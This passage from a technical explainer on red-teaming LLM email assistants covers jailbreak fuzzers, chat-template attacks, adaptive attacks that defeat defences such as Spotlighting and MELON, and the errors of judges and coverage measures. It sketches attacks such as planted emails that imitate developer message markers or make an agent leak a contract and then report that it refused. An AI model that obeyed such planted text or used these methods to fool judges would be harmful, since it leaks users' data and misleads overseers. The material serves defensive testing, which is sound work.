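| Newsletter | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The fuzzer chooses the meeting request even though its success rate is lower than the invoice reminder's, because a rate estimated from 15 attempts is less certain than one estimated from 80. If the next attempt fails, the meeting request's score falls to about 0.74 and the fuzzer goes back to the invoice reminder. With c set to 1, the newsletter would have had the highest score despite its five failures.

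Under this rule, an early success can lead the fuzzer to focus mostly on one seed and its descendants, leaving better attacks elsewhere in the pool untried. Yu and colleagues therefore preferred a variant that arranges the seeds as a family tree. It works down from the original seeds by choosing the best-scoring child at each level, but sometimes stops early and alters an ancestor instead. It also reduces the reward for successes far down a branch, which makes the fuzzer more likely to try other families.

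GPTFuzzer's attacks also worked on models it had not searched against, with success rates of 61% on Google's Bard and 90% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Developers replaced these models long ago, so the figures are now of historical interest, but newer fuzzers still use GPTFuzzer as a baseline and borrow its selection method.

### What the search loses without code coverage

Code coverage lets a conventional fuzzer make progress in stages. If the faulty code lies behind five checks, the fuzzer can save a file that passes the first, alter it until it passes the second, and continue from there.

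Yu and colleagues replaced coverage with success as the criterion for keeping an input as a seed, so when every attempt fails, the fuzzer has no measure of which came closest. Suppose a leak requires the assistant to search the mailbox, open the contract and send it to a stranger. An email that gets the assistant through the first two steps is a promising seed, but GPTFuzzer's rule would discard it along with emails that the assistant ignored.

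Coverage-guided fuzzers also save inputs that reach new code, whereas GPTFuzzer saves every successful attack, so its pool can fill with rewordings of a single trick. A hundred saved attacks may therefore reveal one weakness or many. GPTFuzzer also lacks a signal like the plateau in coverage, from which a tester learns that more fuzzing of the same kind is unlikely to reach anything new.

A tester can recover some of this signal by awarding partial credit, for example one point for each step towards the leak. Others have tried to build a coverage signal from the model's internal activity. Any replacement signal has to be accurate, because the search amplifies mistakes. If the judge wrongly counts a harmless reply as a leak, the fuzzer saves the email that caused it and generates more like it.

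### Two newer fuzzers

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sends the harmful question unchanged and alters the chat template around it. A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation before the model reads it. It contains the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages, labels for who is speaking, markers between messages, and a cue for the model to begin its reply. TemplateFuzz has one rule for altering each of these five elements and can apply several rules to the same template.

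TemplateFuzz also has a better search signal than attack success alone. It scores each template on the share of harmful questions the model answers and on the model's accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The second measure matters because a badly damaged template can make a model repeat meaningless text, which is useless to an attacker but which a crude judge might count as compliance.

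Shen and colleagues tested 12 open models with 520 harmful questions and 100 rounds of fuzzing. The best template for each model succeeded on 90.5% of the questions on average, about 21 percentage points more than GPTFuzzer's best text. The 98.2% figure they emphasise counts a question as answered if any of the five best templates succeeded. Ordinary accuracy fell by only about 1%.

Replacing the guided search with random choices lowered the best template's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 95.6% of questions to 74.0%. The guidance helped, but most of the success came from the alterations to the templates. If this holds for other systems, a team with a limited budget should look for good alterations before refining the selection rule.

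The main results assume an attacker who controls the chat template. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer has this control, but a stranger writing to our email assistant doesn't. For commercial models, Shen and colleagues instead imitated altered templates within ordinary prompts. In a preliminary test with 100 questions and five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best template succeeded on 40% to 100% of questions, and the best five together on 80% to 100%. This version applies to the assistant because a stranger's email can include text that imitates the markers of a new message from the developer. Testers should include such emails among their seeds.

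In June 2025, the security company CrowdStrike described a different design, a prototype that learns which ways of altering prompts work and uses those more often. A language model, a set of fixed rules and a trained classifier evaluate each response, and the results guide the next choice. CrowdStrike reports that the target's refusal score began at 0.971 and fell to 0.875 when the prototype changed the capitalisation of prompts and to 0.681 when it used leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits.

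These are a vendor's figures from internal tests, and CrowdStrike doesn't identify the questions or the model it used. They compare two kinds of alteration with a baseline, so they can't show whether the feedback loop, the main feature of the design, works better than choosing alterations at random. A drop in refusals may also overstate the danger, because a model that misreads a garbled prompt may give a harmless reply.

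### An agent that runs the tests

Dreadnode's tool also automates the choice of method. A tester describes a goal in plain language, and an agent selects from more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transformations and 130 scorers. The agent writes the test script, runs it and sorts the findings by severity.

In a study published in May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues used the agent to test Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, against 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent ran 674 attacks, which took 7,727 trials and about three hours, without the tester writing any code. The strategies included Crescendo, which begins with innocent questions and escalates over a conversation, and two others that search through many rewrites of a prompt. The researchers report an attack success rate of 85%.

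The 85% figure looks too high. The same study classes 401 of the 674 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial jailbreaks and 253 as refusals, which gives a success rate of at most 62%. The study doesn't explain the difference, but dividing its 573 "findings" by the 674 attacks gives 85%. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings came from attacks that the study counted as refusals, and it lists exactly 152 findings as low severity. The headline rate most likely includes refusals that received a slightly raised harm score.

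The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so any gap in what it recognizes as harmful would have affected both. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that automated scorers share the failings of the models they evaluate, and that the agent can misunderstand a goal or choose a poor strategy. They did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. They also acknowledge that this assessment used only a few of the available attacks and that a complete one would take days.

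The study is better evidence about the labour needed for testing than about security. It shows that one person can launch hundreds of varied attacks in an afternoon, which makes frequent testing more practical. Whether this replaces weeks of work is less certain, because nobody timed a human team on the same task. All the goals concerned what a chat model would say, so the results can't show how well the agent would test an assistant that reads mail and calls tools.

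### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Once a team has found successful attacks, it will usually add a defence and run the attacks again. This second run can make the defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examines 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests used fixed attacks, or general search methods that took no account of the defence. Attacks that could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

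Several of these defences would be natural choices for the email assistant. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted email, so that the model is less likely to forget it. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to take before completing the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help.

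Training the model to resist injections did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, but adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters that inspect text for signs of an attack, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. It received each filter's confidence score, which showed partial progress that a yes-or-no verdict would not.

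Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. MELON runs the model twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the material the model's tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from that material rather than the user, so MELON flags it. A search for attacks that had no knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it found messages that did not trigger the tool call when the model was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

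The search method behind these results is a form of fuzzing in which a language model suggests changes and the most promising candidates go on to the next round. It was effective because it ran against the defended system and could adapt to the defence. Once the team has changed the assistant, the successful emails from last month's fuzzing are a fixed library of attacks on the old version. They belong in the regression tests, but the team has to run the fuzzer again to learn whether the new defence works.

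These success rates describe attacks that Nasr and colleagues optimised with generous computing resources, so they don't measure the chance that a single planted email will work. They also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. A real attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may get no feedback except the contract itself, and each failure risks discovery. However, the attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on a private copy. Nasr and colleagues accept that a filter that stops only crude attacks can still be worth having, but its developer shouldn't present a low score on known attacks as proof of security. Surviving an adaptive attack isn't proof either, because a different attacker might succeed.

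Automated search also missed attacks that people found. In a competition held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together broke every case in a selected set, while the search broke 69%. An earlier study cited by Dheekonda and colleagues found that automated approaches succeeded more often than manual ones, at 69.5% compared with 47.6%, across 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts. The two results seem to conflict, but the competition counted a case as broken if any participant succeeded, so its figure is weak evidence of what one tester could do. For the email assistant, it makes sense to do most of the testing with a fuzzer and give human testers the cases it could not break, along with a full description of the defences.

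## Deciding whether a test run failed

A fuzzer can send the email assistant thousands of planted messages, but testers then need a way to decide which runs failed. A memory checker does this for the image parser. The assistant has no equivalent, because whether an action is a failure can depend on who prompted it. For example, sending a contract to an outside address is a leak if a stranger's email prompted it, but not if the user asked for it.

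Testers of language models mostly use four kinds of oracle.

| Oracle | How it decides | What it detects well | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Searches the reply for fixed words or phrases | Exact strings, such as a password | Mistakes any reply without a refusal phrase for a successful attack |
| Trained classifier | A model trained on labelled answers assigns a label | Harmful answers like those it was trained on | Flags borderline answers, and does worse on unusual text |
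| Judge | A general language model applies written instructions | Failures that a tester can describe but can't program | Varies greatly from model to model, and reacts to wording |
| State check | A program inspects what the agent changed | Actions, such as a sent message | Misses any harm that nobody wrote a check for |

### Oracles that read the reply

The usual text-pattern oracle looks for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It counts gibberish or a polite change of subject as a jailbreak, and it misses jailbreaks in which the model apologises but then gives the harmful instructions. AutoDAN, a jailbreak search method, included such a rule, and *TRAP* (2026) found that rule more permissive than judges that required a complete answer.

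Classifiers and judges both read the whole answer. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, which takes time but gives it a fixed task. A judge needs only instructions, so a tester could ask one whether the assistant's summary repeats a false claim from a planted email.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with three small open models used as judges. The comparison used 596 answers that people had already labelled. Precision is the share of an oracle's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. The first column of figures below can be calculated from the other two.

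| Oracle | Answers flagged as harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 45% | | |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 36% | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 8% | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 3% | 88.9% | 5.9% |

Depending on the kind of oracle used, a developer could report an attack success rate of 3% or 53% for the same answers, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which kind produced it. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because HarmBench's developers assembled these answers to validate it and Gao did not tune the judges' instructions.

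A stricter oracle raises fewer false alarms but misses more real failures. *RASET* (2026), a study of attacks on one type of model, found that several evaluators counted garbled output as a successful attack. In that study, requiring a quality score of at least 4 gave the best match with human labels. Requiring a 5 removed the false alarms but missed more of the harmful answers.

### Checking the mailbox

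A tester can check for leaks without interpreting language. The tester puts an invented contract containing a random 20-character code in a test mailbox and plants the malicious email. After the assistant finishes, a short program searches the outgoing mail for any message to an outside address that contains the code. Nobody asked for such a message, so finding one proves a leak, whatever the assistant wrote in its summary.

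The *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated workplaces with an inbox, a calendar and stored files. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask how many appointments there are today, while planted text tells the agent to email a security code to the attacker. One function compares the simulated workplace before and after the run to decide whether the agent completed the user's task, and another decides whether the attacker's goal was met. Both checks are necessary because an agent that does nothing would pass the security check without completing the user's task.

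Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this design to a judge partly because a judge has to read text that may contain the attack. An injection strong enough to take over the agent might take over the judge as well.

This kind of oracle is the most similar to detecting a crash. Like a memory checker, it detects a forbidden event in the running system and always gives the same verdict on the same record. But a memory checker works on any program, whereas AgentDojo needed a separate function for each of its 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. A state check also detects only the outcomes its programmer anticipated. If the assistant translates the contract and drops the code, or puts the price in a calendar invitation to the attacker, our search of the outgoing mail finds nothing.

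One check in AgentDojo misses partial attacks. The attacker's goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The agent often did one but never both, so the recorded success rate was 0%. A tester who cares about either harm needs a separate check for each.

An attack can also fail because the agent is unable to carry it out. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't forward a contract when its own user asks, its failure to forward one to an attacker isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

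### Comparing two runs

Some failures don't change anything in the mailbox. For example, a planted instruction might make the assistant omit the bank's fraud warning from its summary, and a tester has no single correct summary to compare it with.

Metamorphic testing can detect a fault even when the tester doesn't know the correct output. The tester checks a relation that must hold between two outputs. For example, the sine of 37.2 degrees must equal the sine of 142.8 degrees, so a calculator that gives different values for them has a fault.

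A tester could make the same request on two mailboxes that differ only by one newsletter, then check that the assistant sent the same messages both times. Another relation is that if the assistant refuses a request, it should also refuse a paraphrase of it. MELON, the defence that compares two runs of the model, applies a similar idea while the assistant is working. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) cites a catalogue of 191 such relations for language tasks.

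A broken relation shows that something is wrong but may not show which of the two outputs is wrong. An intact relation doesn't prove that either output is correct, since an assistant that leaks the contract from both mailboxes has behaved consistently. The model's randomness can also break a relation, so the tester has to repeat both runs. The altered input must preserve whatever the relation depends on. If a paraphrase turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the model should answer the paraphrase.

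### Three hundred flags and nineteen failures

Moshood and colleagues ran into this last difficulty on a large scale. Their method, LEST, tests models against the claims in their system cards, where developers describe a model's behaviour and how they tested it. They used the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and limited the study to self-harm, violence and bias.

Three researchers found 56 safety claims in the sections they examined. Outsiders could test 29 of these by prompting the model. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. The researchers found at least one relevant test for 17 of the 29 claims among 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. For 11 of the 29, a model complying with a harmful request would be evidence against the claim, and the benchmark requests tested 9 of those 11.

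Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. LEST then altered the requests, for example by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, or replacing one social group with another, and sent 1,836 altered prompts to each model. Three automated classifiers voted on every response and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but apparently complied with an altered version. People reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19 (6.1%), which contradicted 6 of the 9 claims.

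| Result of human review | Cases |
|---|---|
| The alteration had changed the harmful intent | 159 |
| Reviewers could not agree about the intent | 18 |
| Intent preserved or unclear, but the model had not really complied | 94 |
| Intent preserved or unclear, and compliance undecided | 22 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |
| **Total flagged** | **312** |

The two main causes of false flags need different remedies. In the 159 cases of altered intent, the classifiers may have been right that the model complied, but the request had changed. A fuzzer testing our assistant might turn "forward the contract to this address" into "forward this address to the contracts team". Judging responses better won't solve this, so someone has to compare the altered prompt with the original. In the other 94 cases, the classifiers misread the response, and a better oracle could help.

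Checking a sample of the altered prompts beforehand would not have revealed the scale of the first problem. Moshood and colleagues checked 150 of them and found that 89% preserved the harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged cases did. An alteration that removes the harm is very likely to turn a refusal into a helpful answer, so such alterations are more common among the flagged cases than in the full set.

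Repeating the tests would not have helped much either. When the researchers sent the flagged prompts four more times, the classifiers again recorded compliance in about 80% of the responses. In conventional fuzzing, a crash that recurs on the same file is probably a real fault, but most of these flags were wrong even though they were repeatable.

The confirmation rate would still be low if the reviewers had counted every undecided case as a real failure, because the total would be 59, or 19% of the flags. The number of failures the classifiers missed is unknown because people reviewed only flagged cases.

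The figure of 6 claims out of 9 is less reliable, since the researchers agreed only moderately about which claims a compliant answer would contradict. One claim, that Claude "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", came from a passage about a question-answering benchmark for bias. Moshood and colleagues counted it as contradicted because Claude refused to list slurs against Black people but then listed slurs against Asian Americans in all five runs of an altered prompt. That is a real failure, but Anthropic could reasonably answer that the claim was about the benchmark.

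### Why rare failures produce mostly false flags

An oracle can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false flags. Suppose that 2% of runs on the email assistant end in a leak, and that a judge flags 90% of the leaks (its sensitivity, or recall) and passes 95% of the harmless runs (its specificity). In 1,000 runs, the judge would on average flag 18 of the 20 leaks and 49 of the 980 harmless runs, so about 73% of its flags would be false.

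The assistant leaks in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless runs. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are real. The false flags outnumber the real ones because the harmless runs outnumber the leaks by 49 to 1. If the developers improve the assistant until it leaks in only 0.2% of runs, fewer than 4% of the same judge's flags will be real.

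Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) measured this effect in *AVISE*. They tested nine models with 25 scripted conversations in which the user claims to want to prevent a crime. They ran the conversations once as written and once with a second language model adapting each message to the tested model's last reply. The same small judge graded both sets, and the researchers then checked all its verdicts by hand.

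| | Adapted conversations | Conversations as written |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures among 225 conversations | 108 | 19 |
| Flagged by the judge | 113 | 60 |
| Flags that were real | 101 (89%) | 16 (27%) |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 84% |
| Specificity | 90% | 79% |

Much of the drop from 89% to 27% occurred because failures were rarer in the second set. If the judge had kept its original sensitivity and specificity, about 46% of its flags on that set would have been real failures. The judge also became less accurate, perhaps because the scripted conversations produced more borderline replies.

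### Correcting the failure rate

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can estimate the true failure rate from the flagged rate. The flagged rate is the sum of the real failures that the judge catches and the harmless runs that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

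true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In our example, the judge flagged 67 of 1,000 runs, or 6.7%. The correction gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%. It corrects only the overall rate, so it can't show which of the 67 flags are real.

When failures are rare, a small change in the judge's specificity changes the result a lot. If the specificity were 94%, the same 67 flags would imply a true rate of 0.8%, and if it were 96%, a rate of 3.1%. At 93% the formula gives a negative number. To tell whether its assistant leaks in 1% or 3% of runs, a team would have to measure the judge's specificity to within about a percentage point, which takes many labelled harmless runs.

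The error rates must also come from the kind of answers that the tester is grading. Suppose Lempinen and colleagues had measured their judge's error rates only on the adapted conversations and used them to correct its results on the others. The correction would have lowered the share flagged in the others from 27% to 20%, still more than twice the 8% that people found.

Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false flags but, as Gao acknowledges, doesn't add back the failures that a judge with poor recall misses. Precision also depends on how common failures are, so a value measured on one test may be badly wrong for the next. The same judge's precision was 89% on one of Lempinen and colleagues' sets and 27% on the other.

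### Judges misled by what they read

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same 900 answers and the same instructions for sorting them into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across the models. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance, although its labels matched the reference judge's on 78% of the answers.

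The 78% agreement is only slightly better than the 72% a program would have achieved by labelling every answer a refusal, since the reference judge had classed 72% of the answers that way. The small judges had mostly labelled the compliant answers "evasive". Many of the attacks asked for harmful content in the form of a story or a piece of history, and the judges' instructions described evasion partly as a retreat into fiction or general education. Bin Safi's explanation is that the judges responded to the form of the answers rather than their content. Leaving out the three worst judges reduced the gap between the highest and lowest rates on the first set from 25-fold to 2-fold.

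Bin Safi suggests publishing the number of answers in each category, which takes no extra work. A report of 0 compliant answers and 180 evasive ones would prompt somebody to read a few of the evasive answers.

To test directly whether surrounding text affects a judge's verdict, Gao added harmless text around harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. A single sentence of refusal at the beginning reversed the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, depending on the judge. Two people reviewed 80 answers whose verdicts had changed and, after settling five disagreements, concluded that all 80 were still harmful. In two of those disagreements, the added refusal had misled one of the reviewers too.

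The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4% of the answers it judged. It was much weaker against an attacker with access to its weights, who could calculate a short string of tokens to add to an answer. Such strings reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts.

These judges were small, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. But the danger is greater for the email assistant than for a chatbot, because an attacker has written some of the text in the record. A planted email could tell the assistant to forward the contract and then report that it had refused. A judge that reads only the report would probably pass the run, so it should at least receive the list of tool calls too. Testers can also try Gao's harmless additions on their own judge before relying on it. This is a metamorphic test of the oracle, because additions that don't affect the harm shouldn't change the verdict.

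Trained classifiers also misjudge the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) tested four safety judges on sets split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%. When the requests were unaltered, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% on one model's answers and at most 58% on another's. Gao had found the same classifier 90% accurate. However, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only answers that another classifier had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals and left the difficult cases. Their figures therefore measure how well one classifier can check another's flags, and overstate the errors on a complete set of results.

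On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so voting among several judges offers limited protection. LEST also used a vote among its three classifiers.

False flags matter more when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one flag to count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 20 harmless replies have a 64% chance of producing at least one flag. One attack in Schwinn and colleagues' study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it fell from first to last after they corrected for the judge's precision. A fuzzer also makes many attempts, so a tester should confirm its successes before comparing it with another method.

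Some judges do better. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), 94.4% of a judge's "unsafe" labels were correct on a sample of 270 answers. The study reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these appear to be shares of all 270 answers. If so, the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe answers and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones, which are the usual definitions of the two rates. Using the published rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula would then give the wrong result.

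### Reviewing a sample by hand

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 76% of 288 answers, while the judge agreed with one reviewer on 82% and the other on 81%. On borderline cases, a judge may therefore be unable to do better than agree often with one person. Reviewers need written definitions, and at least two of them should label some of the same runs so that the team knows how often they disagree.

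Even so, a team needs a sample of human labels to find out how far its judge is wrong, and whether it overstates or understates failures. In LEST, review reduced the number of failures from 312 to 19. In Bin Safi's study, human labels raised the failure rate. On a sample weighted to represent all 900 answers in the first set, people labelled 27.1% compliant, while the reference judge labelled 16.5% compliant.

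The sample has to include runs the judge passed. In our example of 1,000 runs, reviewers could read all 67 flagged runs and find the 18 real leaks. The other 2 leaks are among the 933 runs the judge passed. If the reviewers read a random 100 of those, they have about an 80% chance of finding neither leak. If they find one, they will estimate that the judge missed about nine leaks instead of two, because each run they read represents 9.33 runs. A modest sample can show that a judge often misses failures, but it can't measure rare misses precisely.

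Searching for the marked code takes very little computation, so the team can check every run of the email assistant for leaks this way and have people look for failures that the search can't detect, such as a misleading summary. People should also read the runs on which the state check and the judge disagree. Some of these disagreements will be judge errors. Others will be leaks by a route that the check doesn't cover, such as the calendar invitation, and the team can then write a new check for that route.

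## Measuring what the tests have covered

Suppose a team has sent the email assistant ten thousand planted messages and found no leaks. That result means little if all the messages were rewordings of one request. Coverage measures are meant to show how much of a system the tests have exercised, which the number of tests does not show. Tools can calculate these measures automatically for ordinary programs, but researchers have had to invent substitutes for language models.

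### Lines and branches

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. Branch coverage counts how many of the possible outcomes of the code's decisions the tests have produced. The repaired image parser rejects a file if its header doesn't match the amount of data. If every test image is valid, the line that rejects files never runs, and both measures stay below 100%. Branch coverage is stricter when a check only adds a step, such as loading a colour palette. One image with a palette runs both the check and the added step, but branch coverage remains incomplete until a test includes an image without one.

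Low coverage is a useful warning because tests can't reveal a fault in code they never run. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that running more statements makes finding a fault more likely. But high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests will find a fault. In the original parser, the faulty copying line ran on every valid image and failed only when a header understated the size.

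Code coverage gives a tester almost no information about a neural network, because the network runs the same multiplications and additions on every input. The same lines run, with different numbers, whether the assistant reads a newsletter or a planted instruction. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input reached 100% code coverage in most of the systems it tested. Branch coverage is still worth measuring for the assistant's ordinary code, such as the part that turns the model's output into tool calls.

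### Neuron coverage and its critics

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a small calculation that combines numbers from the previous layer of the network and passes on one number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons above the threshold on any test) / (all neurons)

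The inputs that reached 100% code coverage activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. But this figure depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a six-neuron network in which the same activations produce 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

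DeepXplore altered images both to activate more neurons and to make several models trained for the same task disagree. It treated disagreement as a sign of error and found thousands of errors this way. In one case, a driving model steered correctly on one image but steered into a guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults attributed to high coverage were probably found by the search for errors that accompanied it. In a separate study, Harel-Canada and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage by modifying two standard attack algorithms to also reward wider neuron activation. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight image and driving models and checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage contained more successful attacks. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation and 33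 showed a negative one.

Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that raising neuron coverage is likely to make tests worse at finding defects. The 33 negative results don't establish this, since about half the results would be negative if there were no relationship, but they do undermine the assumption that higher coverage means better tests. There was more evidence that raising coverage makes the images less realistic, since realism correlated negatively with coverage in 44 of the 64 results. Harel-Canada and colleagues also point to similar doubts about whether code coverage predicts defect detection in ordinary software.

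### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar text

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested neuron coverage and four related measures on four open language models. They left out several other measures, some of which would have required recording activations across all the training data. They measured how much coverage rose when they added 500 prompts of one kind to a set of 1,500 ordinary questions. In the models' attention layers, paraphrases of existing questions raised neuron coverage by 3.2% on average, while jailbreaks raised it by 15.2%.

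The comparison lacks a control, so it's unclear whether coverage responds to jailbreaks the way a tester would want. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the effect of adding 500 new ordinary questions, and the jailbreaks may have raised coverage only because they were unlike the rest of the suite. The largest rise, 24.1%, was in Pythia-12B, one of two models with no safety training to bypass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates in the jailbreaks may explain such rises.

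They also tested whether coverage can guide a search, which is its main use in conventional fuzzing. GPT-4 rewrote jailbreaks over five rounds, and the seeds for each new round were either the rewrites that added the most coverage or random ones. The number of successful jailbreaks reached 32 with coverage guidance and 12 without. However, the guided search already led by 6 to 2 after the first round, before coverage had been used to choose any seeds, so at least part of the gap has another cause. The trial used one model and five starting prompts, and it counted successes without checking how many were different attacks.

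Neural Coverage (NLC), one of the measures that Zhou and colleagues tested, has a more basic problem. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the NLC score, because it is based on how widely activations vary. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite has exercised everything the smaller one did. NLC's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum so that the tester can tell how much remains.

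### RACC

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, replaces the neurons with a small number of directions calculated from harmful prompts. A tester first assembles a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested. The tester then runs the model on each prompt and records the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. RACC does this for four middle layers and averages the resulting coverage scores.

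Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the 100 hidden states differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64. A new prompt x receives a score on each direction j:

f_j(x) = v_jᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

Here h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ₀ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and v_j is the direction. The formula subtracts μ₀ from h(x), multiplies the result by v_j entry by entry, and adds up the products. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and v_j were (0.6, 0.8). A prompt that differed from the average by (6, 2) would score 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2. A prompt that differed by (−4, 3) would score 0, because that difference is at right angles to v_j.

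RACC calculates six kinds of coverage from these scores. Two of them, semantic cluster coverage and cluster boundary coverage, use groups of similar calibration prompts formed in advance by a clustering algorithm.

| Criterion | What it counts, with the default settings |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of the 64 directions on which some prompt scores above 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
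| Feature intensity coverage | Share of score ranges reached, with ten ranges for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 clusters that are the nearest cluster to some prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of pairs of directions on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 on both |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with a prompt that is nearest to them but more than 8 units from their centre |

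All six are shares of a fixed list, so they meet the requirements that Kim and colleagues set out. However, principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive, and some of the criteria count only scores above a positive threshold. With the formulas as written, reversing an arbitrary sign could therefore change the coverage. Using the absolute value of the score would solve this.

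Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. They began with a suite of harmful prompts from one of two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, and added the same number of prompts of different kinds. The table gives the average rise in coverage across the three models. The neuron columns average the five measures that Zhou and colleagues used.

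| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most when Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to a harmful suite. Zhou and colleagues had seen large rises after adding jailbreaks to a harmless suite. These results suggest that neuron measures mostly respond to text that differs from the rest of the suite, whether or not it is dangerous. RACC rises clearly less than the neuron measures when harmless prompts are added, and usually less when paraphrases are added.

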